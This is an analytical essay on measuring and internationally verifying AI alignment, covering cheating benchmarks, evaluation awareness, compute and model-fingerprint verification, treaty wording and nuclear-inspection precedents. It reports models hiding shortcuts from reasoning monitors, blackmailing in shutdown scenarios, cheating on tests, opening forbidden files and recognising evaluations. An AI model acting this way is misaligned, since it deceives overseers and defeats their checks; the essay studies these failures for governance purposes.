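Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Monitors, which are often AI models themselves, check this text for signs of misbehaviour. A test could also use the text, for instance by counting how often it contains a plan to take a forbidden shortcut.

An accident at Google shows how such a count can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

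According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and was not part of any production model. Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

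If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. About 89 of the original 100 were mentioned in the model's written reasoning, compared with about 80 of the 126. An inspector who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have reported a fall of about a tenth, although the total had risen by about a quarter.

This was one small run, and the figures may not carry over to larger models. But a standard that capped the number of admitted shortcuts would give every company a reason to train this way on purpose. Google cites the result as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

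Asking the model afterwards doesn't solve the problem. When AISI questioned models about forbidden actions they had taken in its cybersecurity tests, the models described those actions as wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Reassuring statements beforehand can be just as unreliable. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs because using them would misrepresent its own abilities, then opened the file in its next step.

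### Training for the test

Companies will train their models to pass any test required for sale. Anthropic's experience suggests that a model can be trained to pass an alignment test without being aligned. Fire door tests don't have this problem, because the only practical way for a door to survive the test furnace is to resist fire.

In earlier experiments, models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where engineers were about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training that behaviour out. Training a model on prompts very similar to the test significantly reduced its blackmail rate but did not improve its results on a separate, held-out automated assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave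 admirably, worked better. Anthropic reported that this material improved alignment in general even though it looked nothing like the tests.

Two companies could therefore report the same score even if one had made its model better behaved and the other had just trained its model to pass the test. A regulator who saw only the score couldn't tell them apart. National examiners routinely guard against this by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. An international body would have to keep the questions secret even from its own members, because a government that knew them could help its companies prepare. Secrecy would also prevent companies from checking in advance whether their models were likely to pass.

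Passing a test for cheating also can't stand in for evidence about graver risks. Gray Swan, an American company that tests AI systems, argues that cheating on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. If so, a cheating test could substitute for a test of alignment as a whole. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open-weight models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. Both learned to cheat and kept cheating in new environments with a different structure, and one often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But neither developed the severe misalignment in other areas that the researchers were looking for. A standard on cheating may still be worth having, because customers don't want agents that cheat.

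### Where to put the pass mark

Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of cheating across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences that large are useful to a buyer, but a regulator would still have to decide which rate is low enough.

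Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, says the rate to aim for is "very close to 0%", because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. At 0.8 per cent, a company whose agents met 10,000 such opportunities in a week would have about 80 dishonest actions to find. Whether that is tolerable depends on the work, since cheating in a drawing competition does little harm but cheating in the safety check of an aircraft part could kill people.

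A standard that permits very little cheating also requires a lot of testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent cheats in fewer than one run in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a single case, because an agent that cheats at exactly that rate has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without cheating. AISI gave each model 475 runs in its study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Even if a model had never cheated in those runs, its true rate could have been as high as about 0.6 per cent at the same confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use, and the second assumption fails if the model recognises the test.

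An average can hide a serious weakness. CheatBench averages cheating rates across ten kinds of task, weighted equally. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest average, 11.2 per cent, and did not cheat at all in five categories, but it cheated in 62 per cent of runs in mathematical research. GPT-6 Sol never cheated in software engineering but always did in creative writing. Four of the nine agents compared would pass a standard that required an average below 50 per cent, but none would pass one that required a rate below 50 per cent in every category. Measurement cannot settle which rule to use, and companies whose agents do well in different categories would lobby for different rules.

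### Getting the same result twice

Three of the models appear in both CheatBench and Gray Swan's tracker.

| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan's tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 scored far below the other two models on both tests, which is some evidence that the tests measure something real. But the tests differ on which of the other two is worse. If a law allowed "no more than 10 per cent cheating" without naming a test, whether Claude Opus 5.5 could be sold would depend on which test the laboratory used.

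Chance explains only a small part of such gaps. In UK AISI's cybersecurity study, cheating rates ranged from 7.8 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4, and with 475 runs per model the sampling margin of error is two or three percentage points. The choice of tasks and the choice of judge both matter more than chance. UK AISI used an automated monitor to detect cheating and refined it several times, but it still describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases.

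The software around a model can change the result even more. An AI agent consists of a model and a program, called a harness, that gives the model instructions and lets it use tools. Phan and colleagues ran each of six models in its own company's harness and in a general-purpose one. The cheating rate of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, averaged over the categories, rose from 41.6 to 96.6 per cent. GPT-6 Astra's average hardly changed, from 51.7 to 49.2 per cent, but its rate fell from 90 to 50 per cent in mathematics and rose from 25 to 57.5 per cent in board games.

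The wording of the task can have a similar effect. An earlier chess test asked agents to beat the best available chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply. A reminder to submit their own work reduced cheating in many cases, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder.

A standards committee could get laboratories to agree more often by fixing the harness, the wording and the judge, as fire engineers fixed the temperature curve. But the result would describe the model only in that harness, and a customer who used another could get an agent that cheats more than twice as often.

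### The institutes that test together

Governments have tried to find out in practice how well their testers can agree. Several of them proposed a network of national AI institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and launched it in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members dropped the word "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more exactly.

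The network completed its first joint test in time for the launch. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The trial tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain hallucination", in which a model makes false statements about a text it has been given. None of these tests measures alignment. The institutes wanted the pilot to reveal the practical difficulties of joint testing, and they used an open-weight model because each institute could run it without the developer's help.

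The second exercise, which Singapore led in early 2025, came closer to testing alignment. The institutes tested whether two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, kept to their safety limits in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with prompts meant to bypass the models' safeguards. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers.

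The institutes found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The reliability of the AI judge also varied, which is a bigger problem for setting a standard. If the judge misreads answers in Telugu more often than in English, a model may appear more or less safe in Telugu than it is, and only people who read Telugu can find out which. An international network therefore has an advantage over any single institute, whose staff are unlikely to read ten languages.

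In the third exercise, in 2025, the institutes turned to AI agents. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The participants ran open-weight and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. Because agent testing was so new, they focused on problems of method and gave little weight to how well each model did.

Exercises of this kind can reveal which settings testers have to agree on. A standard also needs an estimate of how much two careful institutes' results may differ for the same model. To get one, every institute would have to run an identical test many times, first keeping the harness and the judge constant, then varying them one at a time. The jump in Muse Spark's score suggests that this difference could be very large for agents.

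In February 2026 the network published a consensus on automated evaluations through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Software runs and scores these evaluations without a person reading every answer, which is the only practical way to carry out thousands of runs. Shared practice should remove some of the accidental differences between laboratories. But it can't by itself show that a test measures alignment, because ten institutes may follow the same procedure and all get the same misleading result from a model that has detected that it is being tested.

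Some members also work together in pairs. In May 2026, UK AISI agreed with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on good practice in evaluation and share research findings, and the UK and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI the following month. Such agreements allow two institutes to share more than they would with a whole network. They do not bring in China, whose labs build several of the models that cheated at high rates in CheatBench. The World Internet Conference has called for coordinated evaluations that produce comparable and reviewable evidence, so experts from Chinese institutions have at least expressed interest in the same goal.

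### A result for a model that will soon change

A fire test on one door applies to the next thousand because the factory doesn't change the design. AI companies, however, replace their models every few months and sometimes change them in between, and alignment does not consistently improve or worsen from one version to the next.

Claude Opus 5 had an average cheating rate of 48.8 per cent on the nine CheatBench categories other than flattery of the user's opinions, while the later Opus 5.5 averaged about 11 per cent. Anyone who had judged the new version by the old one would have been far too pessimistic. The opposite error is also possible. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than current agents, and cheated less often even when they did find one. Some of their apparent honesty came from a lack of skill, so a certificate based on it would have misled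 people about their successors.

AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating among the five models in its cybersecurity study, and attributed the differences in cheating largely to details of how companies train them. If that is right, an examiner cannot update an older model's result by adjusting for the new model's greater capability, and needs to test each version separately.

Further training may also undo an improvement. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce failures in other models, but noted that nobody had checked whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks. It also described the tests as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

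Alignment tests become less reliable as models get better at recognising them. Hobbhahn put awareness of evaluation at 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and at 20.6 per cent in some experimental models later that year. AISI's figure of 96 per cent comes from a different test, so the three figures do not form a trend, but a test that models rarely recognised in 2025 could be nearly useless now. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to conceal their awareness better, which would make it harder to notice that a test had stopped working. Technical standards bodies typically revise a standard every five years, so a test could become unreliable long before the standard that uses it is revised.

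The most serious question is what models will do when they carry out research on other models. UK AISI put three Anthropic models, the newest a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5, into simulations where they worked as research assistants at an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage the safety of future systems. AISI calls the question of what a model will do with such opportunities a significantly harder scientific problem. This is a difficulty for a standard because successful sabotage would weaken the safeguards in the models that the next test is supposed to cover.

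### Standards for what companies do

A regulator can require a procedure even when it can't measure the outcome. Hospitals must sterilise their instruments even if no inspector can say which patients would otherwise have caught an infection. On this view, an alignment standard should cover how companies assess risks, what they document and who reviews their work, and should not require them to measure alignment itself until the science improves.

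*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests that safety thresholds for frontier models suit a group of like-minded governments, because a threshold reflects how much risk they will accept. For a group that includes both the United States and China, it recommends standards for processes, such as plans for responding to incidents. In a 2024 plan that the paper cites, NIST similarly listed incident response plans among the topics that were ready for standards, and methods for interpreting models among those that needed more scientific work.

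The leading companies already produce much of the paperwork such a standard would require. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has 217 pages, with chapters on loss of control and alignment. But in his review *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains that many of the report's scores are impossible to interpret and that Google switched between predecessors in its comparisons, so that the new model always came out ahead. A documentation standard could correct this fairly easily by specifying the comparisons in advance and requiring companies to describe how they ran each test.

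A deeper weakness of risk assessments is that a company can complete every step and still reach a conclusion that a well-informed outsider rejects. Anthropic gathers a large amount of data on each new model and then decides whether it has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger precautions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that this decision rests on overall impressions and that outsiders cannot tell what result would have changed it. He thinks most of the decisions were good but disputes one about the model's autonomy, citing an estimate by the evaluator METR that AI was already speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The standard would be stronger if companies had to write down before the test which result would make them delay a release. An inspector could check whether they had done so without any agreed measure of alignment.

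Outside review depends on whether experts agree, and some evidence suggests that they often do not. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Four researchers scored each set separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in an estimated 53 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. After the discussion, agreement was 68 per cent among preferences held with strong confidence. It reached 77 per cent in a final set of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

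Reviewers would probably agree more often about safety reports than about research plans, because checking whether a company ran a test properly is easier than judging a plan. Still, the 77 per cent figure comes from the clearest cases. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. A single reviewer's approval would therefore mean little. A process standard could require two reviews, a discussion and a published account of any remaining disagreements. AI models can't yet replace the reviewers, as the best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' preferences only 60 per cent of the time.

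The incident at AISI was a rare test of procedures in practice. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then standard in its cybersecurity tests. Staff followed the usual procedure, and the model still acted against outsiders. The response was more encouraging. AISI published an incident report, changed its arrangements and investigated the model's behaviour, while Anthropic analysed it separately. The two investigations appeared on the same day in October 2026, so readers could compare them. Rules for reporting and review could make this kind of response normal, but they would not have prevented the first incident, because nobody yet knew that the procedure was unsafe.

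Some rules about process deal with a known cause of trouble more directly. One such rule, suggested by Google's accident, is that companies should not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and should record any training run in which they did so by mistake. Nobody has to measure alignment to apply that rule, and it would help preserve evidence that monitors need. But an inspector would need to see the company's training records, which are among its most valuable secrets.

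## Whether compliance could be verified across borders

A national regulator can go to court for a company's training records, but an international inspector would have to ask a foreign company for them, and that company's government may suspect the inspector of working for a rival. Verification therefore has to give outsiders solid evidence while showing them as little as possible. Researchers have worked out plausible ways to check which chips a company uses and which steps it takes before a release, but they have no reliable way to check alignment itself. The table lists five possible checks, from easiest to hardest.

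| What an inspector could check | Proposed method | State of the method | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and chips | Site visits, chip registers, satellite images, intelligence | Usable for declared sites, weaker against hidden ones | Computing capacity, military sites |
| The size of a training run | Power meters and network taps | Largely unbuilt or untested | Training code and data |
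| Whether a required test took place | Secure chips that run the test and sign the result | Works at limited scale for less sensitive computations | Model weights, if the chips are insecure |
| Whether the tested model is the one in use | Digital fingerprints, tamper-evident logs, repeated samples | Parts exist, but large-scale use needs research | Customer data, details of the product |
| Whether the model is aligned | Tests of behaviour, readings of internal activity, training records | No agreed method | Almost everything the developer has |

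### Counting chips

Companies train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips that run for months. The chips need buildings, electricity and cooling, so an inspector can visit a declared data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. Nuclear inspectors do similar work when they account for declared uranium. A visit reveals how much computing power a company has, and perhaps that it has a military customer, but need not expose the models.

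Undeclared sites are a bigger problem than declared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates accounting for known data centres from making sure that nobody has hidden ones. The second task requires inspectors to prove a negative, a difficulty that *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) also discusses. A satellite may spot a new building with a large power supply, but it would probably miss a few hundred chips in each of fifty ordinary warehouses. A register that tracked every chip from the factory would help, but it would also have to cover chips sold before the treaty and smuggled chips, whose sales are not reported.

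### Measuring a training run

Counting the chips reveals little about how they are used. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

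Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and training achieves 40 per cent of that speed. Over 90 days, the company that runs it must account for 900,000 chip-days. It declares that it spent 300,000 on training one model, or about 10^25 operations, and 550,000 on serving customers and running small experiments. The other 50,000 may have been lost to repairs and idle time, but they would also be enough for a secret training run of about 1.7 × 10^24 operations. If the treaty's limit is 10^25 operations, an inspector can tolerate that gap for one quarter. But over six quarters, a company could use gaps of that size to secretly complete a training run as large as the declared one.

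Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could help check a company's declaration of the work its chips did. The first is power meters and other sensors, which would estimate the total work. Analysts would check that the declared jobs add up to this total, and a separate computer that both sides trust would repeat small pieces of the declared work to see whether the results match. The second is network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips so that it could be compared with the declaration.

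Engineers could fit some versions of both devices to existing chips, but the strongest network taps need redesigned hardware. A dishonest company might also write code that passes the partial-repetition check while doing something else, and researchers still need tests to catch this. The intercepted data would include valuable code and training material, so the analysis would have to take place on machines that neither side could use to copy it.

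Even an exact measurement is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

### Proving that a test took place

Testers and developers may each have something to hide from the other, namely the test questions and the model's weights. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a way round this called privacy-preserving computation. One party runs agreed code on its private data, and the other sees only the result but can be certain that the right code ran on the right data. For an alignment test, the developer would load the encrypted model and the tester the encrypted questions into a protected part of a chip, which would run the test and sign the score. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* likewise describes ways to check narrow claims without revealing weights,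 training data or test questions.

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, verification already works on a limited scale for computations that are not very sensitive, using security features in recent Nvidia chips. Verifying extremely sensitive computations would require serious investment in data centre security. Computations involving the weights of a leading model are probably that sensitive, since a thief could use the weights without paying for the training.

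The method also depends on trust in the chip. A Chinese inspector who accepted a signature from an Nvidia chip would be relying on an American company's design. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. A valid signature also proves only that some model took the test, so the company could submit a safer version than the one it plans to sell.

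### Matching the tested model to the one in use

An inspector can calculate a short code, called a digital fingerprint, from the file that holds the tested model's weights. Changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. The company's chips would later report the fingerprint of the model answering customers. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Chinese argument for such methods, recommends records that reveal tampering and show which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong adds that cryptography can prove these facts to an outsider without revealing the weights or the data.

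The inspector could also pick past requests at random, repeat them on the tested model and compare the answers. Rare substitutions take many checks to find. If a company secretly used another model for 1 per cent of requests, the inspector would need about 300 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it, and about 30,000 if the company did so for one request in 10,000. These figures assume that the company logged every request.

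Honest companies could fail these checks too. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Baker and colleagues examine ways to control this variation. Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint even if the behaviour hardly changes. But a fingerprint of the weights does not cover the harness, which can also change how often an agent cheats.

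### Checking alignment itself

If all these methods worked, an inspector would know how much computation went into a model, what it scored on the agreed test and whether the tested model was the one on sale. The inspector still wouldn't know whether the score reflected alignment, partly because of evaluation awareness. Baker and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that states may be able to verify that a model scored below an agreed figure on a test of risk, but need a separate analysis to determine whether that rule addresses their concerns.

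Access to training records and weights would help with verification, but these are the secrets that the other methods protect. Researchers also still disagree about how to interpret what they find in them.

Employees may be a better source of evidence. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple and have precedents, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. For example, an engineer could report that managers had dropped a test after bad results. This would prove that the company had hidden evidence, which a treaty can prohibit, but not that the model was misaligned.

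### The US-China study

Any verification method would have to satisfy both the United States and China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines what cooperation between the two could achieve and its limits. The Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, published the study on 24 November 2026.

Shih and colleagues start from lessons of past cooperation. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions a narrow precedent, U.S. and Chinese work on nuclear command and control in 2024, and advises the two governments to begin with one or two similarly manageable topics in AI. ChinaTalk also notes that China hesitates to offer the kind of transparency that arms control depends on. China may hesitate partly because it fears containment. According to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with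 China* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to hold back China's technology.

Governments have to turn broad goals into concrete claims before anyone can check compliance. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that the world must ensure AI always remains under human control. Few governments would object, but an inspector could not test compliance with that statement. An inspector could check most of a much narrower promise, such as one that no company will release a model trained with more than 10^25 operations until an outside tester has run a named test.

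Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Methods from other research illustrate each approach. Oversight could include site visits, audits and interviews. Cryptography could prove that a test ran correctly, and the infrastructure could include secure chips, network taps and power meters. The approaches can cover one another's weaknesses. For example, an employee may know about a data centre that is missing from every register, and a signed log can confirm a date that the employee does not remember clearly.

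Shih and colleagues say that these mechanisms vary in how ready they are for use, and that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. Baker and colleagues think that methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably get around devices on or beside the chips until engineers make substantial progress.

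Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. If American engineers built a network tap alone, Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect it contained a hidden way to steal data, and vice versa. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that research on verification may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals. Joint work would also let each side try to break the tools before relying on them.

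### Time and money

Under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic about the technology. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and check how their owners use them. They think this would be technically sufficient if states implemented it today, but they see no political will to do so.

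The two estimates differ partly because they concern different rules. Scher and colleagues want to halt advances in dangerous capabilities, so their inspectors would mostly look for banned large training runs. A treaty that allowed large runs if the models passed an alignment test would require inspectors to examine each run much more closely. Scher and colleagues' stricter treaty would therefore be easier to verify, though much harder to negotiate.

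The Oxford estimate of a few years counts from the start of a serious effort. *AViD Workshop 2026* records that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a workshop on verifying AI development in May 2026, so the field has specialists but is still small. IFP, an American think tank, has proposed a verification consortium, hardware testing sites and a fully verifiable data centre, but the United States would still have to set these up.

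Cost estimates are less complete. IFP recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the American national AI institute, which has other work besides verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on defeating inspectors. One billion dollars is about twelve times CAISI's proposed annual budget. Verifiers don't have to match a cheat's spending, since one whistleblower can expose an expensive deception, but the comparison suggests that a small testing office could not handle verification alone. Governments could save some time by giving inspectors more physical access, which can often make up for missing technology.

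### The case for audits

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, base their governance model on the process by which companies develop and deploy AI. They argue that rules can constrain this process in ways that outsiders can verify, companies can report and independent auditors can check. The claim is easiest to accept for simple procedural rules. If a company must wait for an outside test before releasing a model, an auditor can compare the test and release dates.

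Reporting is the easiest of the three but the weakest on its own. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) concludes that self-reporting does not replace outside checks, and describes hard-to-falsify audit trails, hardware evidence and whistleblower protection. Auditors also need to state how much they could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes levels of assurance that set out what an audit can and cannot conclude. Under such a system, an auditor who had only read a company's documents could not issue the same verdict as one who had inspected its systems.

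An audit can find a problem without fixing it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks outside testers cannot change what companies do without other tools to support them. It also raises the questions of who would license the auditors and who would pay them. If the developer pays, an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

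Martin and Kelly's claim is therefore convincing for procedures inside a country whose government wants the audit to succeed. It is less certain across borders, where a government may help its company hide a violation and all the unsolved problems Baker and colleagues list apply. The claim also does not extend to alignment. A company could meet every constraint on its process and still release a misaligned model, just as UK AISI's staff followed their usual procedure and still had an incident.

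### A treaty in practice

A hypothetical treaty requires an outside alignment evaluation for any model that can complete half of a set of software tasks, each of which takes a skilled person a full working day. Member states must keep such a model off the market until it passes. A company in one member state has just trained a model that may be above the threshold, and a rival state is watching whether that member state complies.

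The company first measures the model's ability and reports the result to its government, which informs the international body. At this point the inspector has to trust the developer. A company that wants to avoid the evaluation can give the model poor tools and report a score just below the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a treaty proposal from 2025, uses computing power as the trigger instead. Above a set level, it would require audits of the model and of the company's information security and governance. Inspectors can check computing power more easily than ability, but they might miss a model that became much more capable after training through improvements that needed little computing power. The imaginary treaty would work better with both triggers, so that a large training run led automatically to an outside test of ability.

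Declarations would also require more openness than many companies are used to. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release over the previous year, the Korea Times reports.

Suppose an inspector takes a digital fingerprint of a company's model and runs a secret alignment test on it, using secure chips. The score is a reliable record of how that model did on the test, but the inspector has to trust that it is the model the company intends to sell. Repeating parts of the training could link the submitted model to the declared training run, but the inspector would need access to the company's code and data. The inspector must also trust that the company did not prepare the model for the test, unless the treaty gives inspectors access to the training records.

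National law may obstruct such access. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no independent evaluator has a continuing role inside a laboratory during development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that role in the United States, but it is not part of current regulation. Under either system, the international inspector might have to rely on a national regulator's report, and so trust a government as well as a company.

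Suppose the model passes and the company releases it. Six weeks later, agents that use it break into a foreign bank's systems. The rival state complains that the company switched models after the test and that the released model is misaligned.

An inspector can investigate the alleged switch by comparing fingerprints and repeating a sample of logged requests. If the fingerprints and outputs match, the complaint fails, provided the logs are complete, which the inspector may again have to take on trust. The company's government might refuse access because its armed forces use the same data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest following nuclear non-proliferation, where others can presume that a state which refuses to cooperate has broken the rules. A treaty could also make the refusal itself a breach, so the body could reach a decision without inspecting the data centre.

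The complaint about misalignment is much harder to settle. The company says its agents mistook the bank for part of a simulation, and the rival state replies that the agents found a convenient excuse to finish their task. The inspector can repeat the evaluation, but if the model passes again, both explanations remain possible. *International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes letting a network of national AI institutes pause development if it judges the risks unacceptable. They could then act before they knew the cause, but the two governments could still disagree in good faith about the institutes' judgement of the risks.

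### Wording a treaty that inspectors can apply

If a treaty says that developers "shall ensure that their models are aligned", an inspector has no agreed way to check whether they have complied. The main obligations should require actions that leave evidence, such as running a named test before release, keeping training records for five years and reporting an incident within three days. The preamble can still name alignment as the purpose of these duties, which would give members a reason to replace a test that no longer serves that purpose.

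The treaty should define a model to include its harness and tools as well as its weights, and say which changes require a new test. It should also say whether "release" covers use inside the company. Otherwise a developer could use an untested model for months of internal research without breaking the treaty.

Thresholds and tests should go in an annex that members can revise quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, puts its numerical limits in the main text to make the proposal more concrete, but notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime leaves comparable details to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. That approach suits AI better because a new training method could make a limit on computing power obsolete within months.

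Inspectors need a right of access by a set deadline, and the treaty should state what happens if a government refuses. It should also allow certificates to list the model's fingerprint, the test, the harness, the date, the score and the tester's level of access, but not to describe the model as "aligned".

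## What earlier international technical bodies achieved

In other fields, states have made agreements with measurable limits, inspectors and revisable rules, and some of these agreements have lasted for decades. Four bodies are useful comparisons for alignment because each dealt with a subject that few diplomats understood. They are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the expert panels of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the Basel Committee, which writes capital rules for banks. The first three also serve as precedents in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early set of plans for AI institutions.

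| Body | What it measured | Who had the expertise | How its rules changed | What powerful members wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, 1957 | Kilograms of nuclear material | Its own inspectors, with equipment and methods from member states | New model agreements, which each state had to accept | To stop others from getting nuclear weapons |
| ICAO, 1947 | How well each state supervises its airlines | National regulators, airlines, manufacturers | Two-thirds vote of a council; states could opt out by declaring a difference | Safe routes, while keeping control of who could fly them |
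| Ozone panels, late 1980s | Ozone, and tonnes of the chemicals that destroy it | Atmospheric scientists; engineers from firms that used the chemicals | The panels advised; treaty members could tighten existing limits for everyone | The US wanted cuts; several European governments at first resisted |
| Basel Committee, 1974 | A bank's capital as a share of its risky assets | Central banks and the banks themselves | Consensus, then national law | The US and UK wanted Japanese banks to bear the same costs |

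### Kilograms of uranium

The IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors plan their work around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a bomb. Inspectors visit often enough to notice if a significant quantity disappears. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to detect a loss within one month.

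The IAEA's threshold for plutonium is partly a political choice. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA used that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. A threshold for AI models would face similar pressure, since a lower one would require more tests.

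The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) needs its members' knowledge as well as their money. Its regular budget covers inspections, but the agency's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) says that improvements in technology depend heavily on outside contributions. The United States, Russia and China all run programmes to support the agency.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspection system grew slowly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that the first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency did not settle on a model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had secretly worked on a nuclear bomb, partly at a site they had regularly visited. States responded in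 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and, according to the IAEA, is now in force in 144 states.

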